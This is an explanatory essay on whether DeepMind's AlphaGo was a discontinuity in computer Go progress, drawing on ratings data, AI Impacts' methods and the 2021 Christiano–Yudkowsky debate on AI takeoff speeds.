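# Was AlphaGo a discontinuity? Christiano and Yudkowsky on the trend in computer Go

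## Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the program. Between October 2015 and May 2017, successive versions beat a professional player, then one of the strongest players in the world, then the world's top-ranked player. Silver and Hassabis (2016), who worked on the program at DeepMind, write in *AlphaGo* that no program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional without a head start, and that experts had expected a win over an elite professional to take at least another ten years.

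People who forecast AI have disagreed ever since about whether AlphaGo was a sudden break from decades of gradual progress. DeepMind may instead have put far more computing power and engineering into Go than anyone had before, and got roughly the improvement that should produce. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about it in September 2021 because the answer bears on whether very powerful AI will arrive gradually or all at once.

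### Why Go was harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. They score by surrounding empty territory and capturing enemy stones.

In principle a computer can solve a game like this by search. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Even chess has too many possible sequences of moves for that, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. Counting the pieces gives a fairly good estimate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with this approach in 1997.

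Both parts of the method are harder to apply to Go. The first problem is that the tree of possible games grows much faster than in chess. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes roughly 10^360 nodes, more than 10^200 times as many as in chess. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, gives about 38 choices per move for chess. At those rates, a program that checks every line four moves deep has to look at about 2 million positions in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go.

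The evaluation function is arguably the worse problem. All stones in Go have the same value, and whether a group survives can depend on fighting dozens of moves later, so counting stones is a poor guide to who is ahead. Without a decent evaluation function, searching a little deeper doesn't help much. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors had little effect on the strength of Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, while chess programs kept using the extra speed to search further ahead.

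### Ranks, stones and Elo ratings

Go ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan ranks are above that and go from 1 up to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9.

One amateur rank equals roughly one handicap stone, a free move that the weaker player can take at the start of the game. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan amateur two stones should therefore win about half the time. Professional ranks are perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. To put amateurs and professionals on one scale, computer-go.info counts a professional rank as a third of a stone and sets a 9-dan professional equal to a notional 9-dan amateur. On this scale, a 9-dan professional is four stones stronger than a 5-dan amateur.

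The other measure is the Elo rating, familiar from chess, which comes from game results alone. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the players have equal ratings, the expected score E is one half. For a gap of 230 points, 10^(−0.575) is about 0.27, so E is about 1/1.27, or 79%, for the higher-rated player. Since Go has almost no draws, that player should win about 79 games in 100.

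DeepMind equated 230 Elo points with one stone. In the transcript that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano follows this convention and uses "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, even between players so strong that a real handicap stone would be worth a different amount. The conversion is only a convention, and rating systems differ on it. A 1-kyu player beats a 2-kyu player about 71% of the time in the European Go Federation's ratings and about 83% of the time in the American Go Association's.

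### Programs before 2015

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), written for the forecasting group AI Impacts, estimates that programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987. A decade later they were still weak. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. Handtalk won two of the three games, which suggests a strength of about 6 kyu.

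What changed this was Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006 in a form with the name UCT. It gets around the missing evaluation function by playing games out. From a position it wants to judge, the program plays quick, partly random moves until the game is over, when working out the winner is easy. It does this thousands of times and stores the results in a tree. Each round starts at the current position and moves down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest value of

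w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that led to a win, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well so far, and the second favors moves that the program has rarely tried. When the round reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position, plays a game out from there, and updates the counts for every position it passed through. More rounds give better estimates, and many processors can share the work, so more computing power began to make programs stronger again.

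The best-known programs of this kind were Zen, by Yoji Ojima, and Crazy Stone, by Rémi Coulom. Christiano puts the top programs of 2012 at about 4 to 5 amateur dan. Yudkowsky doubted this and suspected that such ranks depended on narrow test conditions such as timed matches. His concern is reasonable for Zen's 5-dan rank on the KGS server, which it earned in 2011 in games with 15 seconds per move. But Zen also beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, twice in 2012, once with five handicap stones and once with four, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, another 9-dan, with four. computer-go.info values four handicap stones at three and a half, so an even chance against a 9-dan professional with four stones implies about 5½ amateur dan. Three games against players in their sixties are weak evidence, but they fit Christiano's figure reasonably well.

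Late in 2014, Go programmers began to try deep convolutional neural networks on the Go board, which resembles a small image. These pattern recognizers had recently transformed image classification.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero work

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position, so the search can ignore most of them. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to run to the end of the game.

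DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million moves from an online server. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. Without search, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that used search.

Next the network played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely, which is one of the most basic forms of reinforcement learning. The improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, still without search.

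DeepMind trained the value network last. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind used one position from each game to train the network to predict the result, minimizing the squared error. The value network therefore estimates how often this particular policy would win from a position. As Dean points out, a perfect value function would give the odds against flawless play, but nobody has games by a flawless player to train on.

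During a game, AlphaGo searches down the tree of moves from the current position. It chooses which moves to try using the first policy network, which imitates people, rather than the stronger one from self-play. The value network scores the positions that the search reaches. A smaller, faster policy also plays some of them out to the end, as older programs did, to give a second estimate. After many rounds, AlphaGo plays the move that has done best.

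Silver and Hassabis report that the finished version of AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the other leading Go programs and beat them even after giving them four free moves.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, did not train on human games. Its network started with random play. The program played against itself using the network and tree search, trained the network to predict the moves and winners of those games, and then repeated the process with the better network. This works because search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network always learns from play slightly stronger than its own. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list other differences: one network replaces the separate policy and value networks, its only input is the stones on the board (earlier versions also used some hand-designed features),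 and the program no longer plays games out with quick moves to judge a position. They credit the new training algorithm with most of the gain.

### The match record

| Version | Date | Opponent | Result | Elo, as measured by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9-dan professional | 4–1 | 3,739 |
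| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 – January 2017 | Professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Master | 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | Announced October 2017 | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Announced October 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 |

Fan Hui was the European champion, and the match took place in private in London. DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016, when it published its first paper on the program.

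AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in a public match in Seoul. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that the games had no handicap and that each player had two hours plus three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games. In the second, it played move 37, which its own imitation network gave a human player about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant move 78, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake. The fifth game was close until the end.

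Lee had been the outstanding player of the previous decade, but by 2016 he was no longer clearly the best, and some rankings put him fourth, with Ke Jie first. Ke lost all three games of his match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and the other two by resignation. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition straight after the match, as Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move*.

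Grace notes that three games don't establish that AlphaGo was the better player overall, so she uses AlphaGo Zero's later 89–11 result against Master. If Master would have won even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, then AlphaGo Zero should have won more than half. She takes 2017 as the year programs reached the level of the best humans. The 89–11 result is also close to what the ratings predict, since a gap of 327 points implies 87 wins in 100.

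### The conversations of September 2021

Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They debated in a written chat on 14, 20 and 21 September 2021, with comments from Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting. They published the transcripts late that year.

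Their main subject was takeoff, the transition from AI with a modest impact to AI far beyond human ability. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the economy first, which gives the world some warning, while in a fast takeoff little of that happens before the decisive system appears. Christiano had proposed a test in a 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky discuss at length. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The interval must be complete because any one-year doubling also falls inside a four-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to come first, and Yudkowsky was happy to argue that it would not.

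Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo as a test case. (They often say "AlphaZero", the name of a later program that also played chess and shogi, but the Go results they discuss are AlphaGo Zero's.) Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though it added very little to existing AI technology. He concluded that a small technical step can produce a large jump in ability. Christiano replied that beating the best human was close to trend after accounting for computing power and how little had been invested in Go before, though he eventually put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead of schedule. They also disagreed about whether a jump in a neglected board game helps predict progress in a technology that attracts enormous investment.

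## How many years ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

Whether AlphaGo broke a trend depends on what the trend was and how far above it a program has to be to count as a break. AI Impacts has the most developed method for answering such questions, although none of its finished studies is about Go. Christiano did a rough version of this calculation during his conversation with Yudkowsky and changed his answer several times.

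### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts uses the word discontinuity for a single advance that lands far above the extrapolated trend. It measures the size in years, meaning how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the calculation for each new record is

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

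Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had averaged 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

A jump of at least ten years counts as substantial, and one of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher then judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, missing the trend line is only weak evidence of a real departure, because almost any new point would miss it.

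The method compares each record only with the one just before it, so a big improvement that arrives in four steps counts as four smaller jumps. After two surprising records in a row, the researchers also treat the faster pace as the new trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contain at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and twelve contain one that is large and robust. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat the figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image classification in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of trend in error rate, though that trend is based on only two years of earlier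 data.

Chess is the closest comparison to Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped ahead of the trend by ten years or more. The most notable jump was four years, in 2008, partly because the association introduced faster computers at the same time.

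Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess strength would jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. The Swedish ratings don't show that pattern, but they are a poor test of his guess because they only cover programs running on ordinary machines, so they can't show a jump from a special-purpose computer like Deep Blue.

### What AI Impacts has on Go

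AI Impacts reported that it had not started or not finished investigating around fifty suggested trends. Its completed work doesn't include a measurement of AlphaGo.

The closest discussion is a short passage in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) about the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in the ability to play several games with the same system. That ability is a different measure from strength at Go. AI Impacts writes that it has not investigated the claim, or whether anyone had worked on that ability before.

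The group's 2020 page on Go instead measures how long programs took to cross the range of human ability. Grace puts this at more than 30 years, so programs clearly didn't leap from beginner to champion. But an average over 30 years can hide a very steep climb in the last two, which is the period AlphaGo's critics and admirers are arguing about.

The trend Christiano used comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace wrote the report as a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

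The evidence for one stone a year is uneven. For the 1990s, Grace used the Ing Challenge, a contest with prizes for programs that could beat strong young players at smaller and smaller handicaps. Progress there averaged a bit under a stone a year, but the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change during a different three-year period. Some of this unevenness arose because the contest recorded progress only in steps of two stones.

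The better data come from the KGS server, where programs played many rated games against people. A version of Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. For the 1980s, Grace had little more than the recollections of people in the field. One of them, the Go programmer David Fotland, warned that early programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no real ratings.

### From near trend to ten years ahead

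Christiano interpreted DeepMind's ratings as showing that AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, about four years earlier. The trend predicts four stones in four years, so AlphaGo Fan was at most a year ahead, and Christiano attributed one of the stones to extra hardware. He thought the best humans were only 1 or 2 stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan. Reaching their level would therefore mean a gain of 5 to 7 stones in four years, which is one to three years ahead of trend before any allowance for hardware. He concluded that beating the best human was "really just not a big discontinuity".

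This is hard to reconcile with the experts' forecast of at least another decade, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) repeated. Christiano replied that DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a bad forecast. He has a point, because the forecast doesn't follow from the trend. On the scale that computer-go.info uses, a program that was 5 dan in 2012 and gained one stone a year would reach the level of a 9-dan professional in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

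But Christiano thought the match against Lee understated the jump, since AlphaGo was still a prototype and improving quickly. So he repeated the calculation for AlphaGo Zero. He credited it with about 8 more stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones above the trend. After subtracting about 3 stones for computing power, he suggested it was 6 years ahead of schedule, then lowered that to 5 to allow for inflated ratings.

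When Yudkowsky objected to measuring in stones, Christiano switched to Elo. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. Five years had passed, so

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware that AlphaGo Zero used during play, and some more for the ratings, which left 7 to 9 years. In a later edit he wrote that his best overall guess was "probably 10 years ahead", and agreed that this was much more than 5 years. He added that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

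The Elo version gives a larger answer partly because the gap was larger than Christiano first thought. DeepMind (2017) shows Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. With AlphaGo Zero's exact rating of 5,185, the gap is about 3,285 points, or 14 stones at 230 points each. Christiano's first estimate was 12 or 13 stones. He also lowered the trend from one stone (230 points) a year to 200 points a year, without explaining why.

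### Stones or Elo points

One of Yudkowsky's two complaints about measuring progress in handicap stones was that they might compress the top of the scale. A nearly perfect player may be unable to give away many free moves however much it improves, so a large gain in winning chances could look like a small gain in stones. He asked how the history of chess programs would look if measured in pawn handicaps. He considered going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years an enormous leap.

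He also objected to choosing a measure in hindsight. He thought Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back can usually find another one that makes events look predictable.

Christiano answered that his stones were Elo units rather than real handicaps, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano responded to the concern about hindsight by pointing out that his graph of Go progress predated AlphaGo. Grace's report is indeed dated December 2013, so nobody could have chosen its measure to make AlphaGo look normal.

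These replies address the charge against Christiano, but how early AlphaGo was still depends heavily on the unit. In real handicap stones, as on computer-go.info's scale, its win over Lee was on schedule. In Elo, the win came more than five years early. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is about 1,840 points above Crazy Stone's, a gain that would take about nine years at 200 points a year but took a little under four.

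With other technologies, too, the size of a jump depends on the trend or measure chosen. AI Impacts finds eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of Royal Navy warships if it assumes a linear or exponential trend, but none if it assumes a hyperbolic one. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness. For Go, at least, Christiano got his final figure of about ten years using the measure Yudkowsky prefers.

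### How easily the answer changes

Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, so small changes to the inputs determine whether AlphaGo Zero counts as one. The most important input is the rate of progress. One stone a year is 230 Elo points a year by DeepMind's conversion, but about 156 points by European winning percentages between neighboring ranks and about 275 by American ones. The table keeps Christiano's gain of 3,200 points in five years and changes only the rate.

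| Basis for the earlier trend | Elo points per year | AlphaGo Zero, years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One rank a year, European ratings | 156 | 15.5 |
| Christiano's estimate | 200 | 11 |
| One stone a year, DeepMind's conversion | 230 | 9 |
| One rank a year, American ratings | 275 | 6.5 |

AlphaGo Zero is well ahead of trend in every row. It passes the ten-year threshold only if the earlier rate was below about 213 points a year, and Grace's data are far too imprecise to determine whether it was.

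The starting date is uncertain too. Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero with "the 2012 system", but the rating of about 1,900 belongs to whichever version of Crazy Stone DeepMind tested. If that version dated from 2015, it came only two years before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero would then be 14 years ahead of a trend of 200 points a year, or 12 years ahead of a trend of 230.

These calculations all treat the climb to AlphaGo Zero as one advance. AI Impacts would compare each version with the one before. The next table does this, using a new calculation that is not from AI Impacts or Christiano. It starts with Crazy Stone at 1,900 points in mid-2012 and uses the AlphaGo ratings in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

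| Version | Gain in Elo | Years since the last version | Years ahead at 200 a year | Years ahead at 230 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,244 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 327 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

No single version of AlphaGo was close to ten years ahead of the trend. Even starting from 2015 instead of 2012 would put AlphaGo Fan only about six years ahead. Strictly applied, AI Impacts' method therefore implies that AlphaGo was probably not a substantial discontinuity.

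That result depends heavily on how often DeepMind announced its progress. If it had kept every version secret until October 2017, the same research would have appeared as a single jump of about 11 years at Christiano's rate. More frequent announcements would have made the jumps smaller. Silver and Schrittwieser's team found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, even though the first version trained went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee's level in 36 hours. It seems more sensible to look at the whole period. From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind gained 2,041 points in two years, which would have taken about ten years at the old rate.

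Go's fast trend also makes its jumps look small when measured in years. According to Grace, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so a ten-year jump takes a little over 500 points in chess, compared with more than 2,000 in Go. An improvement as large as AlphaGo Master's over AlphaGo Lee would have been more than 20 years ahead of trend in chess.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

Both men had doubts about the ratings at the top of the scale. Yudkowsky was very surprised by the claim that AlphaGo Zero had gained 8 stones on AlphaGo. He said he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that Lee Sedol, given a nine-stone handicap, would beat even a perfect player. Christiano thought that ratings from self-play systematically exaggerate the differences between very strong programs.

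A likely reason is that related programs share weaknesses. If a new version fixes one flaw, it may beat its predecessor almost every time without improving nearly as much against other opponents. Very large gaps are also impossible to measure directly. With a difference of 3,285 points, Crazy Stone should beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 160 million games. DeepMind had to estimate the gap through programs of intermediate strength, and the errors at each step can add up.

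Games against people give a partial check. AlphaGo's 4–1 win suggests that it was about 240 points stronger than Lee Sedol. That would put him near 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, about 1,360 points below AlphaGo Master. Master won 60 straight games against professionals, which had less than a 5% chance of happening if its advantage was under about 500 points. So the games support a large margin, but they can't distinguish 500 points from 1,360.

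A little inflation in DeepMind's ratings would change the conclusion. If they overstate the total gain by 200 points, Christiano's estimate falls from 11 years to 10. If they overstate it by a quarter, AlphaGo Zero was 7 years ahead of the trend.

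## Did effort and computing power explain the jump, or did a new method?

The estimates so far compare AlphaGo with the progress that Go programs made per calendar year. That comparison is unfair because a year of work on Go involved more people and computers in 2015 than in 2010. Zen was mostly the work of one programmer, while AlphaGo came from a Google-owned laboratory.

An effort-adjusted trend tries to correct for this. It is the progress one would expect after allowing for changes in hardware, data, staff and money. A simple version with only two of these inputs is

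expected gain = g·t + a·log₂ C + b·log₂ S

Here g is the old yearly rate of progress and t is the number of years. C is the project's computing power divided by what the old trend would have supplied by then, and S is the same ratio for staff. The coefficients a and b are the Elo points gained from each doubling. C is relative to the trend rather than to past machines because g already includes ordinary hardware improvements.

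The hardware coefficient is fairly easy to estimate, since the owner of a program can run it on more or fewer machines. The staff coefficient is much harder to estimate, because that requires comparing several projects of different sizes that worked on the same problem with similar knowledge, and computer Go had no large projects before AlphaGo.

In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), which came out a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, proposed accounting for hardware, algorithms and human effort. His later forecasts about Atari video games show how much this adjustment can matter. He predicted that the best program's median score would end 2017 at 300 to 500% of a professional tester's. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reported that he was right, because a system called Ape-X scored 434%. But Ape-X used far more computing power than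 earlier systems, and the best result he knew of with resources comparable to theirs was 223%, so the forecast was wrong with computing power held fixed.

### A large lab against lone programmers

Brundage applied this reasoning to Go in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a February 2016 essay written after the win over Fan Hui. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program, darkforest. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly. Brundage couldn't find an earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and the only one he knew of that used GPUs was Facebook's, with up to 64.

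He also pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. The version with one GPU was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. He therefore wanted separate records for small teams with small computers and large teams with large ones, since comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two.

His essay adds that the older programs had started to improve quickly before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. The best version of Facebook's program gained 2 to 3 dan in a few months and held a solid 5 dan on the KGS server. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked around 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because Ojima had added neural networks. Irpan (2016), who writes about machine learning, said the news hadn't surprised him, because DeepMind had released a paper on neural networks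 for Go in December 2014. Two other researchers, Clark and Storkey, had released a similar paper ten days earlier.

Some forecasts were much more accurate than the pessimistic ones DeepMind quoted. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on computer poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. But Brundage concedes that progress measured by the best KGS rank had slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had extended the trend again in 2015.

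Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of reported performance. He thought it unclear whether the program had departed from a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modeling such trends.

Christiano made the same argument more confidently in 2021. He said in the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript that large labs "pull an AlphaGo" when they replace an individual programmer at the front of a field. He thought the resulting jump was equal to a few years of progress. He also admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games, and that a forecast of AlphaGo Zero would depend on exactly how progress responds to research spending. He expected most reasonable assumptions about that response to give roughly the right answer.

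### The case for a new method

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that it broke from the trend by at least a decade. He cited DeepMind's paper, whose ten-year figure came from expert opinion rather than a graph of past performance. AlphaGo's method alarmed him more. Human masters learn Go largely by intuition, and a neural network had now learned something similar. He took this as a sign that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms had reached some of its foundations. He did not think Deep Blue's win at chess had been such a sign.

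After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. So AlphaGo can count as evidence against gradualists who failed to expect it, but Yudkowsky didn't predict it either.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows machine learning closely, made a different argument in a comment that Scott Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if another method arrives in time. On this account, Monte Carlo tree search had stalled before AlphaGo, and even in 2021 programs that relied on it alone were far weaker than the human champions. Nothing guaranteed that a second method would arrive, even though a line through the ratings of old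 and new programs may look smooth.

There is decent evidence for the stall. Brundage reports a slowdown, and in exhibition games in 2012 and 2013 programs still needed four handicap stones against veteran professionals. Alexander grants Gwern's point about where progress comes from but thinks Christiano's claim still holds, since progress can be gradual and predictable even if each step depends on somebody's discovery. That seems logically right, but it means that a forecaster who extends the trend line is betting that the next discovery will come on time.

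### How much did hardware contribute during play?

DeepMind published enough test results to check the hardware argument. The table gives the ratings that Silver and Huang's team measured for the 2015 program on different machines.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 176 (about the version that beat Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 3,140 |
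| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU, which a hobbyist could afford, accounts for more than half of the range that impressed Brundage. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already more than 800 points above Crazy Stone. Going from 8 GPUs to the 176 used against Fan Hui added only 250 points, or slightly more than one stone. This agrees with Christiano, who attributed one stone of AlphaGo Fan's lead to hardware.

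The size of the adjustment also depends on which machines in the table one compares. AlphaGo gained about 121 points per doubling from 1 GPU to 280, but only about 54 per doubling from 8 to 280. Five extra doublings would therefore add about 600 points at the first rate or 270 at the second, equivalent to 3 years or 1.4 years of progress at Christiano's 200 points a year.

Silver and Huang's team also tested AlphaGo with parts of the program removed, always on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Without the value network, its rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416. Without the policy network, it fell to 2,077. With neither, it was 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Together, the two networks added more than 1,400 points on a single machine, about five times the gain from going from 8 GPUs to 280.

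Facebook's program allows a rougher comparison from outside DeepMind. It combined a policy network with tree search and could use 64 GPUs, but it played at 5-dan amateur level on KGS. AlphaGo played at a low professional level with 8 GPUs, so computing power during play can't explain the difference. Possible reasons are AlphaGo's better networks, its value network and DeepMind's much larger team.

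The strength of the later versions is even harder to explain by the hardware used during play. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, spread over many machines. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on a single machine with 4. AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee and was 1,446 points stronger. Christiano's allowance of two years or more for hardware applies to the comparison with programs from 2012. Within the AlphaGo series, adjusting for the number of chips would make the jump larger.

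*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Steady gains required exponentially growing computing power, which is why the formula above has a logarithm. This is good evidence that computing power matters a great deal over decades, but weaker evidence about AlphaGo, because a statistical relationship of this kind can't easily separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of new methods that arrived at the same time. The tests on AlphaGo itself are more informative here because they change one thing at a time.

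### Training and replication

A second test is to remove the search and let the network choose moves by itself. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero*, a history of Go programs, puts the first such networks at about the 75th percentile of human players and later ones at roughly the 98th. Programs that used tree search without deep networks had reached the 90th percentile of casual players. The two groups of players aren't quite the same, but it is clear enough that early networks were weaker than the best search programs and that later ones overtook them without looking ahead.

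AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search, according to Silver and Schrittwieser's team. This was within 100 points of the complete AlphaGo Fan system, which ran on 176 GPUs, and more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone. Extra hardware during the game can't explain this rating, because the network evaluates the current position only once before it plays.

But the network got this good through an enormous amount of training. The strongest AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. AlphaGo was unusual even for that period. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the trend in record-setting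 training runs fits much better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

This restores much of the case for the effort explanation. AlphaGo Zero could play on 4 chips partly because DeepMind had done so much of the computing in advance. An adjustment that counts only the hardware used in matches leaves out most of the computing DeepMind used.

Later results suggest that the training did not have to be so large. Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory* lists 2019 papers on three open versions of the program: ELF OpenGo, Minigo and KataGo. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, and it won all 20 of its games against top professionals. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu reports that his program KataGo overtook the final version of ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. He estimated that his improvements reduced the computation about 50-fold compared with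 similar methods.

So two years after AlphaGo Zero, one person with a modest cluster could train a superhuman Go program. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang describes rebuilding AlphaGo as a sabbatical project.

KataGo shows that Google's budget was not a permanent requirement for superhuman Go, which favors the view that the method was the important part. It doesn't show that Wu could have done the same in 2015. His GPUs were several times faster than those of 2015, and DeepMind had already published a method that he knew would work. KataGo's budget is also a poor guide to what the original discovery required, because DeepMind had to spend money on ideas that failed.

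Human data is the only input that the evidence largely rules out as an explanation for the jump. Brundage suspected that the games DeepMind collected from KGS might explain part of AlphaGo's strength, but wrote that it would be hard to know until DeepMind trained a version on self-play alone. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero this way, and it was the strongest version of AlphaGo.

### Can the effort explanation be wrong?

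An adjustment for effort is a test only if some result could contradict it. If its supporters choose the size of the adjustment after seeing the jump, they can make almost any program appear to fit the trend.

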